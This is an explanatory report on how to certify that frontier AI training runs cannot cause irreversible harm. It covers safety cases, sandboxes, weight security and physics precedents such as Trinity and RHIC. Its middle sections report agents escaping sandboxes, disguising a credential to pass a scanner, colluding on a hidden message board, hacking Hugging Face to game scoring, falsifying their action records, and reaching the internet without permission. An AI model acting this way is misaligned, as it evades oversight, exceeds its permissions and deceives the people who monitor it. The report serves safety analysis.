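# Certifying that a frontier AI training run cannot cause irreversible harm

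## What must be shown before a training run starts

A frontier training run trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model that its developer expects to match or exceed the most capable existing models. Such runs last weeks or months, and nobody can measure a new model's abilities before it exists. Certifying a run means deciding in advance, on stated evidence, that it will not cause irreversible harm. AI developers have no settled procedure for this.

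Other fields have faced the same kind of decision. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. NASA quarantined the first astronauts back from the Moon in case they carried lunar microbes, and particle physicists have had to answer fears that a collider might create something that could destroy the Earth. How much of their experience applies to AI depends on what happens in a training run and which parts of it are dangerous.

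### One run from plan to finished model

A company might plan a model with four times the computing budget of its last one. The model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input such as text into an output. Engineers choose the size of the network, the data and the amount of computation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a network with a trillion weights, trained with 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations.

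Most of that computation goes into pretraining. The model receives text and predicts what comes next, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the predictions would have been slightly better. Software compares the predictions with the real text and then discards them, so the model takes no actions at this stage. It still gains abilities, because a model that predicts computer programs well has learned something about programming.

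The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the weights, which lets engineers restart after a hardware fault and lets testers examine a half-trained model. OpenAI's first policy on dangerous capabilities called for tests at least every time "effective" training compute (computation adjusted for better methods) doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. On this coarse schedule, the imagined run would be tested twice beyond the range of the previous model, with the second test at the very end.

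Next, the model attempts tasks in a reinforcement learning (RL) run, and an automated grader scores the attempts. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of the tasks involve tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so the model now issues commands that real computers carry out. Engineers confine this activity to sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments with limited access to files and networks. Suppose the imagined model makes ten million attempts.

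OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had considered frontier RL runs and internal use of frontier models its riskiest work, because both can combine advanced abilities with tools, sensitive systems and network access. RL also brings reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers intended. For instance, a model that must make a failing software test pass may delete the test.

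After RL, staff evaluate the finished model, use it inside the company and perhaps release it. By then it has been running commands on the company's machines for weeks.

### Three routes to lasting damage before release

**Action on the outside world.** A model with tools may escape its sandbox, or use a connection that engineers left open, and interfere with other people's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

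Developers can do much before a run to reduce the risk that the model escapes its sandbox, because the barriers exist before the model does. Engineers can attack the sandbox themselves, cut network connections and check that an alarm halts the run. But they cannot yet measure the abilities of the model the sandbox must contain. A sandbox's success in containing last year's model is evidence about this year's only when combined with a forecast of how much more capable the new model will be.

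A thief who copies a model's weights would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them", according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND. RAND grades protection on five levels. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes level 1 as a defence against amateurs, level 3 against cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and level 5 against a state attacking a priority target. OpenAI and Anthropic are both at or just below level 3, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

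Methods are harder to guard than weights because, as a later RAND report points out, a company can keep its weights in one secure place, while its algorithmic insights are scattered through code, documents, messages and people's heads. An example came in October 2026, when researchers from Cathedral, a security start-up, ran AI agents under Anthropic's bug bounty programme and in under 12 hours reached salary data, meeting notes and staff conversations about advanced models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed this account from The Washington Post in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic replied that the researchers had touched neither model weights nor the code of its AI systems, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. Cathedral and Anthropic could both be right, since the researchers could have reached conversations about models without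 reaching the weights.

A decision made before the run can protect the weights well, because the company can require a level of security before they exist. It does much less to protect methods, which already exist and could be stolen even if the company cancelled the run. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) makes this point against schemes that only block dangerous models. A company with poor security can spread dangerous know-how without building a dangerous model.

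Training can leave a model with a tendency to deceive, or to behave well only when observed, that nobody notices for months. Such a tendency might develop the way reward hacking does. If a grader rewards the appearance of success, ten million graded attempts may teach the model to make its work look successful whether or not it is.

A pre-run decision can do least about the model's dispositions, because there is no model yet to examine. It cannot guarantee that they will be good, but it can require the company to repair faulty graders, set the checkpoints at which testers will look for bad tendencies, and limit what the model can access until they have finished. This can keep a bad disposition correctable for a while: as long as nobody has copied the weights or put the model to work, the company can delete the checkpoint. Deletion no longer undoes the damage once the model has written code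 that other systems depend on or has helped to train its successor.

### What counts as irreversible

Irreversible harm is large-scale damage that nobody can undo once it has begun. Damage can meet one of these conditions, scale or permanence, without the other. A model that wipes a company's database does serious damage, but backups may restore the data. Buhl and colleagues define catastrophic risk by scale alone, as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage, or serious disruption of the social and political order. Those deaths would be permanent, but a society could repair much of the economic damage.

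The theft of a model's weights injures no one on the day it happens, but the developer can never withdraw the model afterwards. It makes sense to treat this loss of control as the possible start of irreversible harm rather than wait for an injury. The same reasoning applies when a developer deliberately publishes its weights. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed weak safeguards for "irreversible release" among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. The first gap it listed was the lack of any definition of acceptable harm.

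Irreversibility matters because developers normally learn by correcting failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a typical case. Staff using a new long-running model saw it fail in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on these failures, and then restored limited access. It reasonably took the episode as support for gradual deployment. But this method depends on a first failure that people can survive and repair, and irreversible harm may occur without one.

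### "Cannot happen", "very unlikely" and "not observed in tests"

People who say that a run is safe may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

The claim that a training run cannot cause irreversible harm covers every possible course of events, so it needs a physical or mathematical argument whose premises hold whatever the model does. Such arguments are rare for computer systems. For example, a machine without a network connection cannot send data over a network, but people still read its output and carry drives in and out of the room.

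The closest equivalent in AI is the inability argument, which holds that a model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for making this argument about cyberattacks. The argument usually rests on tests of what the model can do, so it is only as good as the testers' ability to draw out the model's full capabilities. It is trivially true at the start of pretraining, when the network can do nothing, but it weakens every week after that because the run is meant to make the model more capable.

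A claim that irreversible harm is "very unlikely" needs a probability, or at least an upper limit, and a credible account of where that figure comes from. Engineers can sometimes estimate such a probability from the failure rates of separate parts, provided that the parts fail independently. No comparable record of failures exists for models that haven't been trained yet. The reasoning behind the estimate may also be wrong, which matters more the smaller the estimate is.

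"Not observed in tests" is the easiest claim to establish and the weakest. If the model escapes its sandbox in a fraction *p* of its attempts, the chance that *n* independent tests are all clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A thousand clean tests therefore cannot rule out an escape rate of 3 in 1,000, which would mean 30,000 escapes across the ten million attempts of the imagined run. By the same 5% standard, testers would need about thirty million clean tests to show that the expected number of escapes is below one, three times the number of attempts in the run.

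Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the tests resemble the run and that the model behaves the same way in both. The first assumption failed for OpenAI's long-running model, and the second fails if a model can recognise a test. Clean tests are still useful, but only as support for a further argument about why the model or its barriers would hold.

### The four parts of a safety case

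Safety engineers combine evidence of such different strengths in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Safety cases developed in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on the older practice of checking designs against fixed rules. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI set out the general form of a safety case for frontier AI, building on academic and government proposals from the same year.

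A safety case has four parts. The objectives state what "safe enough" means, for instance a limit on risk. The arguments are a hierarchy of claims that, if true, imply the developer has met the objectives. The evidence supports the claims, and the scope sets the conditions under which the safety case is valid. The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers assume the system is unsafe until they see a convincing argument that it is safe. After a reviewer examines the case, someone else, such as a board or a regulator, may make the decision.

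Buhl and colleagues sketch each part for a model on general release, but warn that the sketch may not be sufficient. The right-hand column below adapts their sketch to a training run that has not started.

| Part | Sketch for a released model, from Buhl and colleagues | The same part before a run |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Less than one chance in ten million a year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths | A similar limit, covering the run and whatever it sets in motion |
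| Arguments | The model lacks the ability to cause such an event | The model will stay too weak, or the barriers will hold whatever it tries |
| Evidence | Tests of the finished model, reports from outside attackers, expert advice on capability limits | Forecasts from smaller models, attacks on the sandbox, security audits, tests of earlier checkpoints |
| Scope | Anyone with a free account may use the model, while an AI monitor flags misuse | A named run on named machines, with listed tools and a ceiling on compute |

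Scope may be where a pre-run safety case most easily goes wrong. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system they will answer for. They can draw it so tightly that some risks never enter the argument, or so widely that they must answer for things they do not control. Cathedral's researchers got into Anthropic through flaws in outside software for administrative and sales work, after failing for days to break Anthropic's own software. A safety case limited to the training cluster would not have covered that outside software.

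Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that some engineers think they create false assurance. Westover objects that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable AI model is safe. Westover expects that companies under commercial pressure would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

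### Why company policies were built around release

Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The policies METR studied rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer must add stronger safeguards. An earlier edition found that companies typically planned tests during training as well as before and after deployment, and set conditions for halting development. But the main checkpoint was release. As late as 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applied its risk assessments to externally deployed models, and to internal use only in some cases. Academic work had the same emphasis. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe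 to deploy.

This was sensible for two reasons. Thresholds can't be applied before training because there is no model to measure. Much of the concern was also about misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and an unreleased model has few users who could misuse it. Both reasons weaken once models act through tools during their own training. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, says that risks are now "emerging earlier, during AI development itself". OpenAI's later *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run.

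Deciding before training instead of before deployment addresses one of Westover's complaints, that blocking deployment may stop a company too late. But it worsens the other, because the developer has to argue about a model that nobody can test. The argument also has to cover more, since a case for release describes a more or less fixed system. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of improvements to prompting and surrounding software, plus further training on roughly a tenth of the original compute, and requires a new case once the model exceeds those limits. A full training run exceeds them by design, so a pre-run case has to hold for every checkpoint or state the point at which it expires.

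Checkpoints make the second option practical and split the decision in two, one before pretraining and one before the RL run. Before pretraining, the developer has only forecasts and smaller models as evidence, but the argument can rest mainly on security against theft because the new model will have no tools and its outputs won't be sent anywhere. The RL run is more dangerous, but there is also more evidence by then, because testers can examine the pretrained model before anyone gives it a command line.

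## Harm during testing and the runs paused because of it

OpenAI designed its long-running model to work alone for long periods, and the model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. But the same persistence caused failures that the company's existing tests had missed. In one internal test, which OpenAI described in July 2026, the model found a better way to train a small language model. It was told to post the result only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the public benchmark's rules called for submissions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Instead of giving up as earlier models had, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the result on GitHub.

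OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other competitors had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. The harm was trivial but permanent, because the competitors could not unlearn the method.

On another occasion the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked a login credential, the model disguised it to get it past the scanner and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI's older controls judged one action at a time, and each action could look acceptable on its own. The company therefore built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.

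Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One missed command would have killed every process on the model's machine that the model had permission to kill. It timed out before it ran, so the low rating seems partly due to luck.

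### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the same day its security staff traced a break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI's own models. The company had been running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. Of these, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and some were impossible because they contained mistakes.

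Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on its own exercise. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, where they left more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

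Most of these agents were trying to cheat. They had worked out how to produce the hidden answers but believed the scoring software would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how that software worked. OpenAI had never switched the check on, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI's customers lost no data. OpenAI's timeline shows how long the activity went on before anyone understood it.

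| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During an RL run, one agent left a note asking others for a missing file | |
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | One OpenAI team saw examples of both |
| 4–8 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out a shared internal service | Security staff rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board, and evaluations resumed |
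| 8 July | Agents set up a new board and regained internet access | |
| 10–12 July | Agents collected credentials and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI had no monitor reading the agents' reasoning in these tests |
| 13–19 July | Agents turned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July; an OpenAI security alert followed on 19 July |
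| 20–21 July | | OpenAI made the connection, told Hugging Face and disclosed its role |

The alert came eight days after the agents first took credentials from Hugging Face's production servers and more than seven weeks after the first warning signs. OpenAI had the information, but the people who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. They treated the outage as a security fault in one service and fixed it.

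OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company had used its investigation of the incident to make the monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour. The result is good evidence that the monitor would catch a repeat, but weaker evidence that it would catch a new kind of attack.

### An evaluation, not a training update

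The attack took place during an evaluation. The agents' weights were fixed throughout, and the model learned nothing from what they did at Hugging Face. A developer could therefore accurately say that no training run caused the harm.

The distinction between training and evaluation matters little for certification. The first message board appeared during an RL run, on the same internal service that the agents later used in the evaluation. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible, and found that unauthorised communication between agents and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had both increased as training went on. Training had rewarded some of the probing. Escapes during RL may be worse than escapes during an evaluation, because a successful escape can earn a high score and make the next one more likely.

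A pre-run safety case also depends on tests of successive checkpoints, and testers often remove safeguards to see everything the model can do. In OpenAI's later experiments, adding the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A developer could leave those protections on during capability tests, but would then learn less about what the model could do without them. Tests of dangerous abilities therefore need containment at least as good as the training run's, and a safety case that covers only weight updates would omit these tests.

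### The first pause, July and August

OpenAI first responded by stopping its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume.

OpenAI raised a second concern on 7 August, when it announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model it had been testing. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)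 reported that the company had paused internal work that fell short of its stricter security requirements.

OpenAI had not yet shown that Astra was this capable, but it tightened its controls because its tests could not rule it out. A safety case likewise puts the burden of proof on the developer to show that a system is safe.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had halted reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It gave no start date, but the Associated Press later placed this first halt in July. OpenAI's largest planned RL run remained on hold while staff gathered evidence from smaller runs. The company also extended its monitoring to all RL training and evaluations involving tool use by models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its existing models. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30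 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring on this scale takes roughly 20% as much compute as running the monitored models, not counting the compute used to update their weights.

The large run restarted on 28 August, after OpenAI had put new safety and security requirements in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The announcement, published on 1 September, also confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. It described a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, which placed tempting targets near the hardest ExploitGym exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56% of the tests without production safeguards, and Astra did so in none.

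This is encouraging evidence about Astra. It is less useful for deciding whether to restart the large run, because OpenAI intended that run to produce future versions of Astra, which might behave differently. The test was also for a failure that the company already knew about and had started training its models to avoid.

### The second pause, September and October

More incidents came to light within days. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that on 5 September OpenAI acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Independent researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

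On Friday 25 September OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case they found access keys for Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. In another they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Hours later the company announced that it had paused training of its latest models (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press).

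Later reports point to a separate event as the reason for the pause, although the timing had suggested it was the government websites. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI paused after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. Citing Bloomberg, 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026) reported that the model was supposed to be training in isolation and had connected to another company's chatbot.

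This second breach did far less damage than the first, but it is more troubling for certification. In August OpenAI described controls designed to prevent a single compromised component from opening a path to the internet. It restarted the large run only after putting its new requirements in place, but within weeks a configuration error gave a model some internet access.

OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and said it expected to pause again as AI developed. On 28 September it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent, and persistence had already caused trouble in the long-running model. The next day OpenAI published guidelines calling for a written safety case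 before any frontier RL run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026).

Training resumed four weeks after the pause. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that on 23 October OpenAI announced it had restarted RL and internal use of its most advanced models, with no internet access during frontier training. After the Hugging Face incident, the company had left a few connections open for measurements, logs and identity checks. It then had its own agents attack these connections. The agents found flaws in nearly all of the connected services, and these flaws gave them limited routes to the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. The company patched the flaws and tightened its network restrictions.

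The October decision had better evidence behind it than the August one because OpenAI had attacked the barriers with its strongest models and removed all internet access. But the attacks also showed that the environment had been much weaker than the company thought when it restarted its largest run.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in a small number of runs took sustained action against real people. It named three changes it would make before resuming: tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of how it designed its tests. By 1 October it had made them and could resume most of its evaluation work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Outsiders can check a list of changes against what was done, which they can't do with a company's promise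 to wait until it feels confident.

### Anthropic's August conclusion

In August, Anthropic at first argued that its safeguards prevented the kinds of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If so, a pause would have delayed Anthropic's work without making it much safer.

About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it, too, had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during an AI Security Institute cybersecurity test. Anthropic found that the model had continued to treat its environment as a simulation even after encountering evidence that it was connected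 to the live internet.

The two statements could both be true if Anthropic meant the safeguards in its own systems, since that incident took place in someone else's test. Still, the company had found reason to stop some training, and it later described new controls, including a system that blocks apparent escape attempts as they happen and a default ban on most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April.

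The two companies had similar problems but gave the public opposite accounts of whether a pause was needed, and outsiders could not check either company's judgement from its account. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards organisation, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

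### From reversible to irreversible harm

These incidents caused little irreversible harm. Companies can revoke stolen credentials and rebuild servers, and OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Some effects were permanent, since nobody can be sure of recalling private data once it has been public, but they were small.

The incidents show that a model can act on the outside world before its release, the first route to lasting damage, and that its developer may take days to notice. Any plan that relies on stopping an escaped model has to allow for a delay like the eight days in July, at least until faster monitoring has been shown to work.

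They provide much less evidence about how likely irreversible harm is. Five OpenAI episodes had harmless outcomes: the GitHub submission, Hugging Face, the wiki, the government websites and the chatbot connection. By the same 5% standard as for clean tests, five harmless outcomes cannot rule out a 45% chance that any one such episode causes irreversible harm, but they are also compatible with a chance close to zero. The episodes were not really independent either, and the next models will be more capable.

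The damage stayed limited at least partly because of the agents' goals and when their runs happened to end. Redwood Research attributed the agents' behaviour to score-seeking rather than a longer-term scheme. Some agents refused to join the attack, and some took steps to stop the transfer of private data. Activity on the message board fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, a week before OpenAI's alert, and METR could not establish why so many ended then. A pre-run safety case could not count on similar goals or timing for a model that does not exist yet.

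In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a personal view, but one of METR's findings gives it some support. The agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsifications. A more capable model might falsify its records on a larger scale, which would leave investigators with far less evidence they could rely on.

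## How physicists ruled out catastrophe by calculation

Physicists used the laws of nature to argue that the first atomic bombs, and later particle colliders, would not cause a catastrophe. Such arguments are better than a record of harmless incidents because the laws hold whether or not anyone has tried the experiment. These arguments are the strongest form of certification available for an experiment without precedent, yet critics found real faults in them.

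### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Edward Teller, a physicist who worked on the first atomic bombs, feared that an explosion might be hot enough to start fusion in the air. Fusion of light nuclei releases energy, and air is mostly nitrogen. If nitrogen nuclei reacted fast enough, each heated layer might ignite the next until the whole atmosphere had burned. Teller took the idea to colleagues including Hans Bethe, who headed the bomb project's theoretical division, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

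Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out an answer in 1946 in LA-602, a Los Alamos laboratory report. They treated the problem as an energy budget, in which a reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces more energy than it loses. The reaction first releases its energy as the motion of particles. These particles keep the surrounding air hot by colliding with it, but they also pass energy to electrons. Fast electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei, and air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without heating anything nearby.

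The three physicists compared energy gains and losses over a range of temperatures. Their "safety factor" was the energy lost divided by the energy produced, so a reaction would die out at any temperature where the factor was above one. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that each nucleus had a target area as large as its physical size, that every hit caused a reaction, and that each reaction released a generous 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV).

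The abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, states that radiation losses "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions". But the margin narrowed as the temperature rose, and near 10 MeV, roughly 100 billion degrees, the safety factor was only about two, which the authors found disquieting.

They gave two reasons why this narrow margin did not matter. First, reaching such temperatures would take bombs with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than any then under consideration. Second, the radiation escaping from so large a fireball would collide with hot electrons and carry off still more of their energy.

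*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* did not present its argument as a proof. It assumed that the burning would spread as a simple flat wave, and it left open a "distant probability" that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself. It also warned that a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through earth shock and radioactive contamination. It called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

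In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory calculated what it would take to start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in a planet's atmosphere or oceans. The Earth's oceans would need twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb of 20 million megatons to set them off. Weaver and Wood concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances.

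### What had been settled before the Trinity test

LA-602 dates from August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, the first atomic explosion, so nobody could have used it to approve the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier, unpublished report in 1943. Bethe recalled in a 1991 interview, printed by Scientific American, that Konopinski's work at Los Alamos had shown ignition of the atmosphere to be "incredibly impossible". It is unclear how closely the wartime calculation resembled the later one.

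Teller was less certain than Bethe, at least in hindsight. In October 1945 he told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risks had been greater at Trinity than they would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the conclusions before Trinity had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was arguing for the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to make the earlier uncertainty sound large.

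A third account comes from Arthur Compton, a senior leader of the project. According to Inside Science, he called ignition "the ultimate catastrophe" and thought it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk it. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

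The physicist Adrian Kent could find no basis for this number. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he points out that LA-602 contains no probability estimate and nothing from which to derive one. Kent asked Bethe about the number, and Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

Bethe thought the conditions for ignition were physically impossible to reach, while Compton apparently thought ignition was a real risk, but just small enough to take. If Buck's account is right, Compton, one of the project's leaders, approved the test on a weaker claim than its physicists had made.

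### Strangelets and the survival of the Moon

Fifty years later, physicists faced a similar question about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York that smashes gold nuclei together. The worry was that these collisions might create strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing many "strange" quarks, a type of particle not found in ordinary nuclei. Some kinds of strangelet might absorb one nucleus after another until they had converted the whole Earth into strange matter.

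Public alarm may have begun with a 1999 remark by the physicist Frank Wilczek, who compared strangelets to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes any ocean it touches. Brookhaven's director then commissioned a safety report from four scientists, including Wilczek, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts.

In their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and two colleagues argued mainly from theory and listed four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to survive long enough to do damage, the collider would have to be able to make such a lump, and the stable form would have to carry a negative charge. A positive strangelet would gather electrons and sit harmlessly inside ordinary material. Using a generous model of how strangelets might form, the team estimated that RHIC would make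 a dangerous one about once in 10<sup>46</sup> collisions. They expected the collider to produce about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions over its ten-year life.

That estimate depended on an imperfect understanding of how quarks behave in large groups. Physicists also relied on the cosmic-ray argument, which holds that similar collisions have already happened in nature. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some are heavy nuclei. Over five billion years, iron nuclei have struck iron in the Moon's surface about 10<sup>28</sup> times at energies that an older Brookhaven accelerator had reached, without converting the Moon into another form of matter.

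Cosmic rays striking the Moon are an imperfect comparison for RHIC because any strangelets produced would move at different speeds. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so a strangelet it made would keep moving at close to the speed of light and would probably break up in the lunar soil. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet made there could be almost at rest. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) instead uses rare collisions between two cosmic rays travelling in opposite directions, which could also leave a strangelet almost at rest.

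Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift in space until newly forming stars swept them up. The strangelets would then make the star collapse in something like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, which limits how often strangelets can form. Dar and colleagues calculated that the chance of making a strangelet at RHIC was below 10<sup>−19</sup> per collision, or 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> over ten years.

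Jaffe and colleagues found a gap in this argument too. A strangelet might live long enough to start consuming a laboratory but decay during the millions of years that a star takes to form. They considered this highly contrived, but conceded that observation alone could not provide a wholly satisfactory limit. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, identified several more ways the limits could fail, some of them new.

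### A small probability of six billion deaths

Kent's later objection would apply even if all these limits were correct. The collider physicists had treated probabilities such as 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> as obviously tiny without considering how many people a catastrophe would kill. Kent multiplied the probability of catastrophe by the world's population, then about six billion, to get the expected number of deaths.

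| Evidence used for the limit | Highest chance of catastrophe in ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron on iron, at the older accelerator's energies | 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | 0.12 |
| Moon, gold on iron, at the older accelerator's energies | 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 12,000 |
| Moon, iron on iron, at RHIC energies | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 60,000 |
| Moon, gold on iron, at RHIC energies | 1 | No protection |
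| Supernovae, main limit | 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 120 |

The first four limits come from Jaffe and colleagues, and the last comes from Dar and colleagues. The evidence from the Moon is most reassuring when the natural collisions are least like those in the machine, and it provides no reassurance when they match the machine's collisions in both energy and the use of heavy nuclei.

Kent argued that expected deaths are a fair measure because societies are normally averse to risk, so a small chance of killing everyone should count as at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number. A limit of 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> on the probability of catastrophe allows up to 120 expected deaths. No government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, so that limit could not justify running it.

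Kent then compared the limits with British nuclear waste policy, which allowed at most a one-in-a-million annual risk of an accident that would typically kill a handful of people. Applying the same standard to an accident that would kill everyone gives a maximum risk of about 10<sup>−15</sup> a year. Counting future generations, roughly 10<sup>17</sup> lives over the Earth's remaining billion years, lowers it to 10<sup>−22</sup>.

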